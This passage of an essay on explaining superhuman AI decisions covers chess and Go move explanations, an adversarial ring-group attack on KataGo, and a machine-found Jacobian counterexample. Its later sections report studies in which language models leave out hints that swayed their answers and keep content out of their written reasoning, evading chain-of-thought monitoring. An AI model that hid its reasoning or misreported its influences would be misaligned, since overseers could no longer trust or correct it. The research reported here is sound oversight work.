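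Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing players on positions that seem to suit an idea but lack the feature that makes it work. In the bishop puzzle, they could rearrange Black's pieces so that the pawn on h6 no longer weakens the king. A grandmaster who had only learned to distrust natural moves, or who remembered the pattern, would probably still play the bishop to g5, while one who understood the reason would play it to e3 straight away. The researchers could then ask the successful players to write down what they had learned and give only those notes to a second group. If the second group also improved, and did better than a third group given notes on unrelated positions, the successful players would have put an idea into words that others could use.

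A lack of improvement is just as hard to interpret. By 2020, Korean professionals' play after move 50 had not visibly improved. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that positions at that stage may be too complex and too different from one game to the next for anyone to find new principles. Perhaps there are no principles to find. It is also possible that a player could understand exactly why a program's 80th move was good but never meet a similar position again, so her results would not reflect what she had learned.

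A Go professional who now presses from the fifth line in the right positions, as AlphaGo did with move 37, has learned something from AlphaGo or its successors. She can explain the move only if she can also say what makes those positions right.

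## Whether an explanation of a superhuman move can be checked

A Go professional's account of when and why pressing from the fifth line works may be wrong. If she learned the move from a program that plays better than anyone alive, no human teacher can correct her just by looking at the board. In practice, players settle on the best reason they can think of. This is an inference to the best explanation (IBE), and it can go wrong if the true reason never occurred to them.

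### The best of a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen points out that IBE chooses only among explanations that somebody has already proposed, so the one it selects may be "the best of a bad lot". Believing a hypothesis requires thinking it more likely to be true than not. The evidence may show that one hypothesis is better than its rivals, but anyone who then believes it must already have thought that the true explanation was probably among those proposed.

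In the chess example, the expert assumed that exactly one of her three purposes was the main reason for the king move, and she ended up 72% sure it was the diagonal. Suppose she sets aside 40% for a reason she hasn't thought of and divides the other 60% among her three purposes in the same proportions as before. To take account of the program's second choice, the bishop move, she needs to know how likely that choice would be if the reason were the unknown one.

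| Chance of the bishop move if the reason is unknown | Diagonal | Rook | Passing the turn | Unknown reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores unknown reasons | 72% | 20% | 8% | – |
| 10% | 57% | 16% | 6% | 21% |
| 40% | 35% | 10% | 4% | 52% |

The diagonal is about 3.6 times as likely as the rook in every row. But whether she should believe it depends on a number she can't estimate, because "some other reason" doesn't predict any particular second choice. Douven raises a similar problem for a defence of IBE, along lines Lipton once proposed, that adds "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses so that the list must contain the truth. The extra hypothesis is usually too vague to compete as an explanation.

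When a teacher explains a pupil's move, her list of possible reasons is probably complete, because she knows the ideas the pupil knows and many more. She can't assume this when the move comes from a program that plays better than she does, because the move may be good for a reason no human player has noticed. The moves people ask about are also a biased sample, because the famous ones are those that don't seem to serve any of the usual purposes. For Move 37, a 40% probability for unknown reasons may well be too low.

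### Replies to the objection

One reply is that people have a natural talent for thinking of the right hypotheses, as Peirce believed. Van Fraassen answers that natural selection favors traits that succeeded in the past, and that this doesn't make our new theories likely to be true.

Another reply is that we have to choose from the hypotheses we have. Van Fraassen compares this to a walker in the mountains who must either jump a crevasse or spend a night in the open that would almost certainly kill her. She jumps, but that doesn't show she expects to get across. A player whose clock is running may likewise have to act on her best guess about a program's move without believing it.

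The philosopher Stathis Psillos gave a more promising answer, that scientists' background knowledge rules out most hypotheses in advance and makes it likely that the truth is among the few that remain. Richard Boyd had argued similarly that scientific methods depend heavily on accepted theories, and that the rough truth of those theories best explains why the methods succeed. Critics called Boyd's argument circular because it is itself an inference to the best explanation (IBE). Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) replied to Psillos in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that it is enough for van Fraassen's argument if the truth may well be missing from the hypotheses considered. He doesn't have to show that it is probably missing, because defenders of IBE are the ones who need it to be probably among them.

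Chess and Go players have had centuries to work out what moves can be for, so their background knowledge makes a good list of candidate explanations likely for most moves. It helps less with a move like Move 37, which went against that knowledge.

Other philosophers change the rule. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, allows the inference only to someone who already has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, so it comes fairly late in an inquiry. Theo Kuipers keeps the inference but weakens its conclusion to the claim that the best hypothesis is closer to the truth than its rivals. Our expert could accept this weaker conclusion in every row of the table. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, calls replies that reformulate IBE "revisionary" and those that find a mistake in the objection itself "reactionary".

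Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, finds the replies by Psillos and Lipton unconvincing, but argues that our justification for believing an explanation doesn't come from comparing it with rivals. This suits games, because a player can test an explanation on new positions regardless of what the rivals are. Lipton's requirement that the best explanation also be good enough likewise supports judging an explanation on its own merits. Douven notes that philosophers still lack a criterion for "good enough", and success on new positions could serve as one.

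### From better to best

Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, divides inferences to the best explanation into two steps. First, scientists show that one hypothesis is better than its rivals, usually because the rivals contradict the evidence or need unsupported assumptions. Then they conclude that it is the best of all. Norton finds that in famous cases from the history of science, scientists argue for the first step at length but often take the second without comment.

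Darwin, for example, collected many facts that made sense if species had evolved but no sense if a creator had made each one separately. He tacitly assumed that these were the only two options. J. J. Thomson concluded that cathode rays were charged particles after experiments counted against the rival view that they were waves in the ether. Quantum theory later described electrons as having wave-like properties, a possibility neither side had considered.

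Suppose a commentator shows that Move 37 wasn't meant to take territory and concludes that it was meant to build up the centre. To justify that conclusion, the commentator also needs some reason to think that the move had no other possible purpose.

A computer can sometimes check completely whether a Go move saves a group of stones. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems on full-size boards in which a solver worked out whether a group could survive. Each solution is a complete proof, so nobody has to rely on an expert's judgement. The solver also marks a relevance zone, the part of the board that matters to the proof. It is much harder to check that saving the group is what makes the move the best on the whole board.

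### Testing ideas on new positions

In October 2026, Press and Golubev published *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, which describes a way to check explanations without proving them. They asked language models why the chess program Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each answer had to be a *motif*, a feature that a position either has or lacks, written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. A motif explains the preference if it is true in the positions that follow the better move and false in those that follow the weaker one. The explanation is therefore contrastive, and a computer can check it.

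1. They drew 100 starting positions from master games. In each, the best move kept a modest advantage, worth roughly a 57–61% chance of winning, and a weaker alternative lost it. They left out forced mates, which already explain themselves.
2. Stockfish continued play after each of the two moves, along several branches. The researchers kept only quiet positions, with no check and no obvious capture pending. This gave 12 positive positions after the best move and 12 negative ones after the alternative.
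3. They added eight near misses. These also begin with the best move, but the player with the advantage later makes a weaker move and loses it, so the positions look much like the positive ones.
4. The language model saw four positive and four negative positions. The researchers then tested its motif on the other eight of each kind and on the eight near misses, which it had never seen.

The motif's score is the lowest of its three results:

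$$\text{score} = \min(a_{\text{positive}},\ a_{\text{negative}},\ a_{\text{near miss}})$$

where each *a* is the share of that group on which the motif gives the right answer. A motif that is right on seven of eight positive positions, six of eight negative ones and two of eight near misses scores 25%. For each starting position, the researchers averaged the scores of up to three motifs that had fitted the examples reasonably well.

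The near misses reveal when a motif describes only an accidental difference. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the positive positions from the negative ones. But it was also true in a near miss, where the advantage was gone, so the advantage probably didn't depend on the pawn.

Models that Press and Golubev prompted directly produced many motifs like this. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. In one position, its motif checked only that White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5, which fitted the examples but scored zero. This is a small example of a bad lot, since the motif agreed with all the evidence the model had but was worthless as an explanation.

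Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, builds a library of general motifs before explaining any move. The model proposes a motif, and software tests it on 200,000 positions, half winning and half losing for the player to move. "Ahead in material", for example, is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. A motif stays in the library if its rate in winning positions is more than one percentage point higher than in losing ones and it doesn't largely repeat a better motif. After 100 proposals, the software explains a particular move by choosing motifs from the library that fit the eight examples.

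| Model | Prompted directly | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |

All eight models in the study improved at chess, by about 16 percentage points on average, though DeepSeek's gain could be due to chance. All eight also improved at Go, where KataGo supplied the evaluations. Fable 5 rose from 15.9% to 31.4% at Go, but at draughts it did better without the library.

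These scores are based on the lowest of three group results, so they are not shares of right answers. A rule that tossed a coin for each position would be right about half the time in every group, but its lowest result would average about 35%, which is more than any model achieved at chess. The directly prompted models scored far less because their motifs often gave the same answer on positive positions and near misses, which guarantees a zero in one group or the other. Some of the library's gain could therefore come from motifs whose answers vary more from one position to the next. A comparison with meaningless rules whose answers vary just as much would have shown whether this was the case.

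There is some evidence that the motifs capture more than that. They had already proved more common in winning positions than in losing ones. Press and Golubev also built simple programs for evaluating positions, each from a set of ten motifs. Programs built from higher-scoring sets tended to agree more often with Stockfish about which line was better (a correlation of 0.66). It is less clear which part of the method helps, because in shorter runs three of four models did better when they proposed motifs without seeing their earlier attempts or any feedback.

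Even a perfect score would show only that a motif generalises. Press and Golubev say they are not measuring whether the motifs reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. A motif could sort all 24 new positions correctly even if Stockfish computes nothing like it.

### What chess masters preferred

The researchers also asked 15 titled players, most of them one or two ranks below grandmaster, to compare explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations of why one was better. Both explanations came from the same model, one from each method, and the player chose the better explanation. The players preferred the library's explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference.

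When two masters answered the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On the questions where everyone agreed, the share preferring the library rose to 74.6%, but the interval was even wider, from 48.4% to 94.7%. The masters also read prose that another language model had polished, whereas the score measures the code behind it, so a clumsy sentence could have led them to vote against a good motif.

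The masters chose the explanation with the higher score 60.8% of the time, again with an interval that just includes 50%. If this figure is about right, an explanation that strong players prefer is somewhat more likely to work in new positions, but their preference is a poor substitute for testing the explanation in those positions.

### A program that seemed to understand groups

People also explain a program's moves by saying what it understands. Much of Go depends on whether a group is alive, meaning that the opponent can't capture it. KataGo attacks weak groups and defends its own so well that people naturally say it knows which groups are alive. That hypothesis accounts for a great many of its moves.

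Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with the opponent mentioned earlier, a program they had trained only to beat KataGo. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the opponent was weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it.

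Roughly, the opponent led KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't detect the danger until one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the strategy from the game records. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

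KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that such positions rarely come up in human games. Ordinary play had therefore given people no reason to distinguish the hypothesis that KataGo correctly identifies which groups are alive from the hypothesis that it does so unless they form a ring. Nobody had considered the second hypothesis until a program searched for positions where the first one failed.

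Developers have had trouble removing the weakness from later programs. Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developer added ring-shaped groups to its training games, and the retrained program learned to beat the original opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new opponents against the retrained program and tried two defences of their own.

| Defence | Result against a new opponent |
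|---|---|
| Extra training on such positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Lost 56% of games, even with 65,536 simulations per move |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer opponents | Lost 81% of games with 512 simulations per move |
| A different type of neural network | Also lost to ring-shaped groups |

Most of the new opponents used variations on the same strategy. People find these no harder to defend against than the original, but the programs had to learn them more or less one at a time. These results are from 2024, and newer versions of KataGo may do better.

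A forum post about the attack, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, gives two interpretations of KataGo's failure. KataGo may almost have the human concept of a living group, with one or two faults that more training could fix, or its judgement may be wrong in a great many ways that nobody has found yet. The later experiments fit neither interpretation neatly. The faults were mostly of one kind, which suggests a limited gap, but Tseng and colleagues couldn't eliminate them, and they also found a separate weakness unrelated to rings.

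In normal games KataGo judges groups better than any professional, and people have blind spots too, so its blind spot doesn't show that it understands nothing about groups. Its creator, David Wu, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". But anyone who had explained KataGo's moves by saying that it grasps what players mean by a living group would have made badly wrong predictions in these games.

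### Convincing, predictive and faithful

An explanation can meet or fail each of three standards. It is convincing if people who know the game accept it or prefer it to the alternatives. It is predictive if it gives the right answer in cases not used to devise it. It is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the program's decision, and establishing that takes something like the interventions on Leela's network.

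| Explanation | Convincing? | Predictive? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motifs from direct prompts | Masters chose them in 40.1% of comparisons | Rarely | Not tested |
| Motifs from the library | Masters chose them in 59.9%, which may be chance | More often, but still unreliably | Not tested |
| "KataGo knows which groups are alive" | Apparently, until 2022 | In ordinary games, but not against the trained opponents | Not as it stands |
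| "KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups" | Yes, and other players repeated the result | Yes, people used it to win | Partly |

The last row is marked "partly" because the evidence from inside the network is incomplete. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring in one of them. A few units in one layer reacted very differently to the two positions, and the extra training changed the same units in a similar way. These results suggest where the misjudgement arises but don't prove that those units cause it.

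How much a predictive test proves depends on where its cases come from. KataGo appeared to recognize living groups and would have passed any test made up of ordinary games, but it failed when someone searched for positions to defeat it. Press and Golubev's near misses are a mild version of such a search, since they are harder than random positions but nobody chose them to break a particular motif. A stricter test would use an opponent that searches for positions where a given motif fails.

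Stockfish and KataGo labelled the positions as positive or negative, so a motif's score measures its agreement with the program. This is reasonable where the program is reliable. In a position with a ring-shaped group, though, KataGo's labels might be wrong, so that a true explanation scores badly and a false one scores well. For small endgames and some life-and-death problems, an exact solver could label the positions instead.

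Press and Golubev also used their Go library on Move 37. They compared the move, P10, with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives, played each of the four out for eight moves, and found three features that were present after P10 and absent after the others. The library that Opus 5 built for Go has 35 features, and if each had an even chance of being present in any position, about two would show this pattern by luck, so three is not many. Researchers would have to test the three features on more positions, including near misses, to find out whether they explain why P10 is good. Only DeepMind could test whether AlphaGo chose the move because of them.

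## What carries over to decisions outside games

Press and Golubev could score an explanation of a chess move because Stockfish could play on after each of two moves and evaluate the results. Very few decisions outside games allow such a test. Board games have four features that make their moves easier to explain than most decisions:

1. The rules are fixed and complete, so an exact solver can deduce the best move in a small endgame without knowing anything about the rest of the world.
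2. Everyone agrees on the aim. A good move is one that helps its player to win.
3. Replay is cheap. Researchers can restore a position, change one stone or one number inside the network, and run the program again.
4. The game ends in a score, which doesn't depend on what anybody believed about the moves.

| | Fixed rules | Agreed aim | Cheap replay | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A move in Go or chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
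| A counterexample in mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a proof check |
| A language model's answer | For some questions | Usually | Of the model's writing | For some questions |
| A loan | In part | No | Of the program only | Only if the bank lends |

### A counterexample nobody could explain at first

Mathematics is the closest of these to a game, and a mathematical result can be certain before anyone can explain it. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. At each point, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume nearby. Where it isn't zero, inputs close to that point all have different outputs, so we can work back from an output to its input if we know roughly where the input is. The conjecture was that if the determinant is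 the same non-zero number everywhere, no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are, so we can always work back.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map from three numbers to three numbers that breaks this rule. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he found it using the language model Fable 5. The map is

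$$
\begin{aligned}
F(x,y,z) = \big(\, & (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy), \\
& y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy), \\
& 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \,\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

A reader has two things to check. One is that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes a page of algebra or a moment on a computer. The other is that these three inputs all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0):

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
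- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

For (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates are zero.

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the example in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their entry is dated the day of the announcement, and they mention that verifications in Lean, another proof checker, appeared the same day. So within a day, people could be certain without trusting Fable that the conjecture is false in three dimensions, and therefore in higher ones, though it remains open in two.

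The check does not show why such a map should exist. Tao points out that the map has degree seven, so its determinant could have had degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, over a thousand coefficients have to vanish. A map made of three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each polynomial. Tao writes that the example looks like "a massive miracle" when seen this way.

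The verification satisfies Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation about as well as anything could, with the rules of algebra as the laws and the formula as the condition. But as with the chess endgame tables, someone can follow every line and still not see why the result is true.

### What Tao's account added

A day after the announcement, Tao posted a version of the geometric explanation that had emerged by then. He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic.

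1. *Different inputs can share an output.* A cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3 is (*s* − 1) times (*s* − 2)(*s* − 3), but it is also (*s* − 2) times (*s* − 1)(*s* − 3), and so on. Three pairs of factors lead to the same product.
2. *We can still work back if we know roughly where we started.* Suppose the linear factor had the root 1, and a small change moves the cubic's roots to 1.01, 2.02 and 2.97. The linear factor's root must now be 1.01. This works as long as the linear and quadratic factors have no root in common. Tao ensures that they don't by fixing a number called the resultant, which is zero only when they do.
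3. *The pairs form an ordinary three-dimensional space.* A pair has five coefficients. Fixing the resultant at 1 and one coefficient of the cubic at 1 leaves three dimensions. Tao then shows that three freely chosen numbers can label all the remaining pairs, with polynomial formulas in both directions.

After the first two steps, it's no longer surprising that a map could be reversible nearby but not overall. The three inputs in the check no longer look like a coincidence either. Tao's formulas turn their shared output into the cubic *s*²*t* − *t*³/4, where *t* is a second variable. This cubic is the product of *t*, *s* − *t*/2 and *s* + *t*/2, and each input corresponds to choosing a different one of these as the linear factor.

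| Input | Linear factor | Quadratic factor |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | *t* | *s*² − *t*²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | *s* − *t*/2 | *st* + *t*²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −*s* − *t*/2 | −*st* + *t*²/2 |

Steiner thought we should be able to vary the property an explanatory proof depends on and see what changes. Here the property is that the cubic has three different factors. If one factor is repeated, as in *s*²*t*, the linear factor can't be *s*, because the quadratic would then contain *s* as well. Only one pair is left, so the map should reach that cubic from a single input. Nobody would have predicted this from the original check, but it is correct. The cubic *s*²*t* corresponds to the output (0, 0, 0), and the only input that leads there is (0, 0, 0).

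The third step works only if we fix the right one of three kinds of coefficient. Tao proves by calculation that this kind works, but admits that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why. So the counterexample is partly explained, and Tao can identify exactly where the explanation stops.

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, start from the formula instead. They show that some simple properties explain which combinations of variables appear in it, but leave the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction yields the whole formula, including the coefficients, up to a trivial change of variables. It also explains why the formula can be inverted near each point but not overall, which is what most mathematicians would ask.

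None of this explains why Fable proposed the map. A causal explanation would have to trace the model's search, and Tao's account would be just as good if Fable had reached the formula by a different route. Similarly, the reasons Move 37 at P10 is good are the same for AlphaGo and KataGo. But the mathematicians explained the map itself within a day or so, perhaps because it fits on three lines and they could use all the tools of algebraic geometry on it.

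The gap between certainty and explanation isn't due to AI alone. Tao's construction is itself a proof, so if somebody had found it first, the certainty and most of the explanation would have come together. AI can also help explain results. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several of his calculations.

### Reasons in a language model's own words

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If those steps accurately described what produced the answer, they would give us a plain-language explanation of the model's choice, which KataGo can't provide. Whether the steps are accurate is a separate question from whether the models reason by abduction.

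Text can be easy to follow without being faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility (whether a person can follow the steps) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed), and treats faithfulness as a separate matter. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithfulness in causal terms. Information from the prompt should reach the answer through the written steps, not around them. This requires three things:

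- The steps determine the answer.
- They include everything in the prompt that affected it.
- Changing them changes it.

The last requirement applies Woodward's test to a model's written working. Suppose a model multiplies two large numbers step by step in writing, and we change a digit halfway through. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on the written steps to get it.

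Most experiments test whether the steps leave something out. The researcher plants a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours B, and checks whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the model's answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test with 12 openly available models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answers.

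These percentages are rough. Young cites a separate 2025 experiment that put DeepSeek-R1 at 39%, not 59%, and reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. The gap between the models' working and their answers was even larger. By keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their working but only 28.6% of the time in the answer they gave the user. Someone who reads only the answer would usually get reasons that leave out the hint.

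The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in ordinary use. A model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason did better here too, though not perfectly.

Even when every step is relevant, a reader may not be able to tell which ones mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, took advantage of the fact that a model's writing is cheap to replay. They stopped a model after each step, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached the same answer as before:

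$$
\text{importance of a step} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text including the step}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before it})
$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of a point. The two remarks look similar, but the first changed nothing, while the second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the text and guessed which steps were important did better than a simple baseline but much worse than was possible.

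These were small models working on mathematics. Du and colleagues also found that longer reasoning helped one model mainly because the share of problems it was likely to get right from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Their conclusion that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins seems too strong, because each of the 50 replays still included the rest of the written reasoning, which may have produced the correct answers.

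### Models that need to write less

The most recent evidence is about whether models need the written steps at all. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

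AISI gave models mathematics problems and had them answer without written working. As ifeng (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested had solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models had difficulty controlling their written reasoning. Recent models are better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this is still difficult for them over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave things out unprompted.

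*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines where these abilities come from in OpenAI's models. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more reasoning without writing it down, and some design changes also increased this ability. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, could make a model better at controlling what it writes. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better do more unwritten reasoning.

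Neither ability is a direct measure of faithfulness, and Wang, Low and colleagues call both imperfect stand-ins for how well people can monitor a model. A student who can do a sum in her head may still write out her working honestly. But when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, some of its reasoning has to happen in the writing. This is a reason to take the writing seriously as an explanation, though it now applies to fewer problems than it used to.

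A chain of thought easily satisfies the pragmatic theory, since it answers the question in words the person understands and can be extended to answer follow-up questions. It satisfies the causal theory only if changing the steps changes the answer in the expected way, and often nobody has checked this. For some purposes, it doesn't need to satisfy the causal theory. If a model writes out a proof, for example, a reader can check each line, and the proof supports the theorem even if the model reached its answer another way.

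### A decision about a person

Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to a woman who runs a market stall. Unlike a Go player studying a move, she wants to know what actually counted against her, so an unfaithful reason does matter here. Irregular income might be a sensible reason to refuse a loan. But if the program refused her because of her postcode, telling her that her income is too irregular would be wrong, and she could spend a year steadying it without improving her chances.

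A bank that refuses a loan can rerun its program with the applicant's income raised by £3,000 and everything else unchanged, to see whether the refusal becomes an approval. This gives the applicant a contrastive explanation that meets Woodward's test, and the program's rules and weights supply a full derivation of the decision. But the kind of explanation that worked best in chess, showing what would have followed from the alternative, isn't available, because nobody will find out whether she would have repaid the loan.

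This also limits what the bank knows about the program's reliability. Say the program approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 665 of them (95%) repay. The bank's records would look the same whether 60 or 270 of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid. The bank could estimate that number by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would lose money on bad loans, and it still wouldn't know whether any particular person it turned away would have repaid.

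People also disagree about what a good decision is. The bank wants a profit, the applicant wants a fair chance, and a regulator may want similar people to get similar treatment whatever it costs the bank. A program can serve one of these aims very well and neglect the others.

The case for requiring an explanation rests partly on these features. An applicant who learns that the program used an income of £2,800 can point out that someone left off a zero. She could not check her own file if she knew only that the program had a 95% success rate. She can also object to an accurate reason that she thinks nobody should use. US law has long required lenders to tell applicants the main reasons they were rejected, which treats an explanation as something lenders owe applicants as well as a way to improve lending decisions.

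The philosopher Alex John London argued the opposite for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still use lithium without a settled account of why it works. They were justified in using both because they had evidence that the drugs helped. Medical theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, so a treatment with a convincing explanation may be worse than one supported only by careful trials. London concludes that requiring programs to be explainable could harm patients if the explainable ones are less accurate.

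Like Go professionals, other human experts don't always meet the demand for an explanation, but people still rely on them if they are usually right. Stuart cites a four-year study in which ecologists often developed skills before anyone had spelled out the corresponding methods.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want explanations for some further purpose, such as having grounds to trust a result or catching discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve it. For instance, an auditor could check for discrimination by comparing the program's refusals and errors across groups of applicants, without knowing how it reaches its decisions.

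Testing a model on past records can miss dangerous errors. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The models rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was true in the records, because doctors had usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger. The model would have passed a test on past records, and people noticed the error only because they could read a simpler model's rules.

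London could fairly answer that this was the wrong test. A trial of the program as the hospital meant to use it would probably have exposed the problem, although some patients might have been harmed before it did. Even a good trial can miss problems in the kinds of case it leaves out. KataGo was public for years before anyone found that it misjudged ring-shaped groups, and far more people had been testing it than are likely to test a hospital's software.

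Tested reliability therefore seems enough for some decisions about people but not others. When a program reads a scan, a biopsy can often show later whether it was right, and patient and doctor both want the correct diagnosis. A patient can reasonably accept an unexplained result from a program with a good record on patients like her. She may still need reasons when choosing a treatment, because that choice depends on her values as well as her diagnosis.

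The loan differs on both counts, because the bank never learns the outcome for the people it turns down, and they have not agreed to its aims. Krishnan's audit would help protect applicants as a group, but it would not let the stallholder correct a mistake in her own file. For that she needs a faithful explanation. A language model's account of why it refused her would not be enough on its own, because such models often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer. The bank would also have to change the inputs and run the program again.
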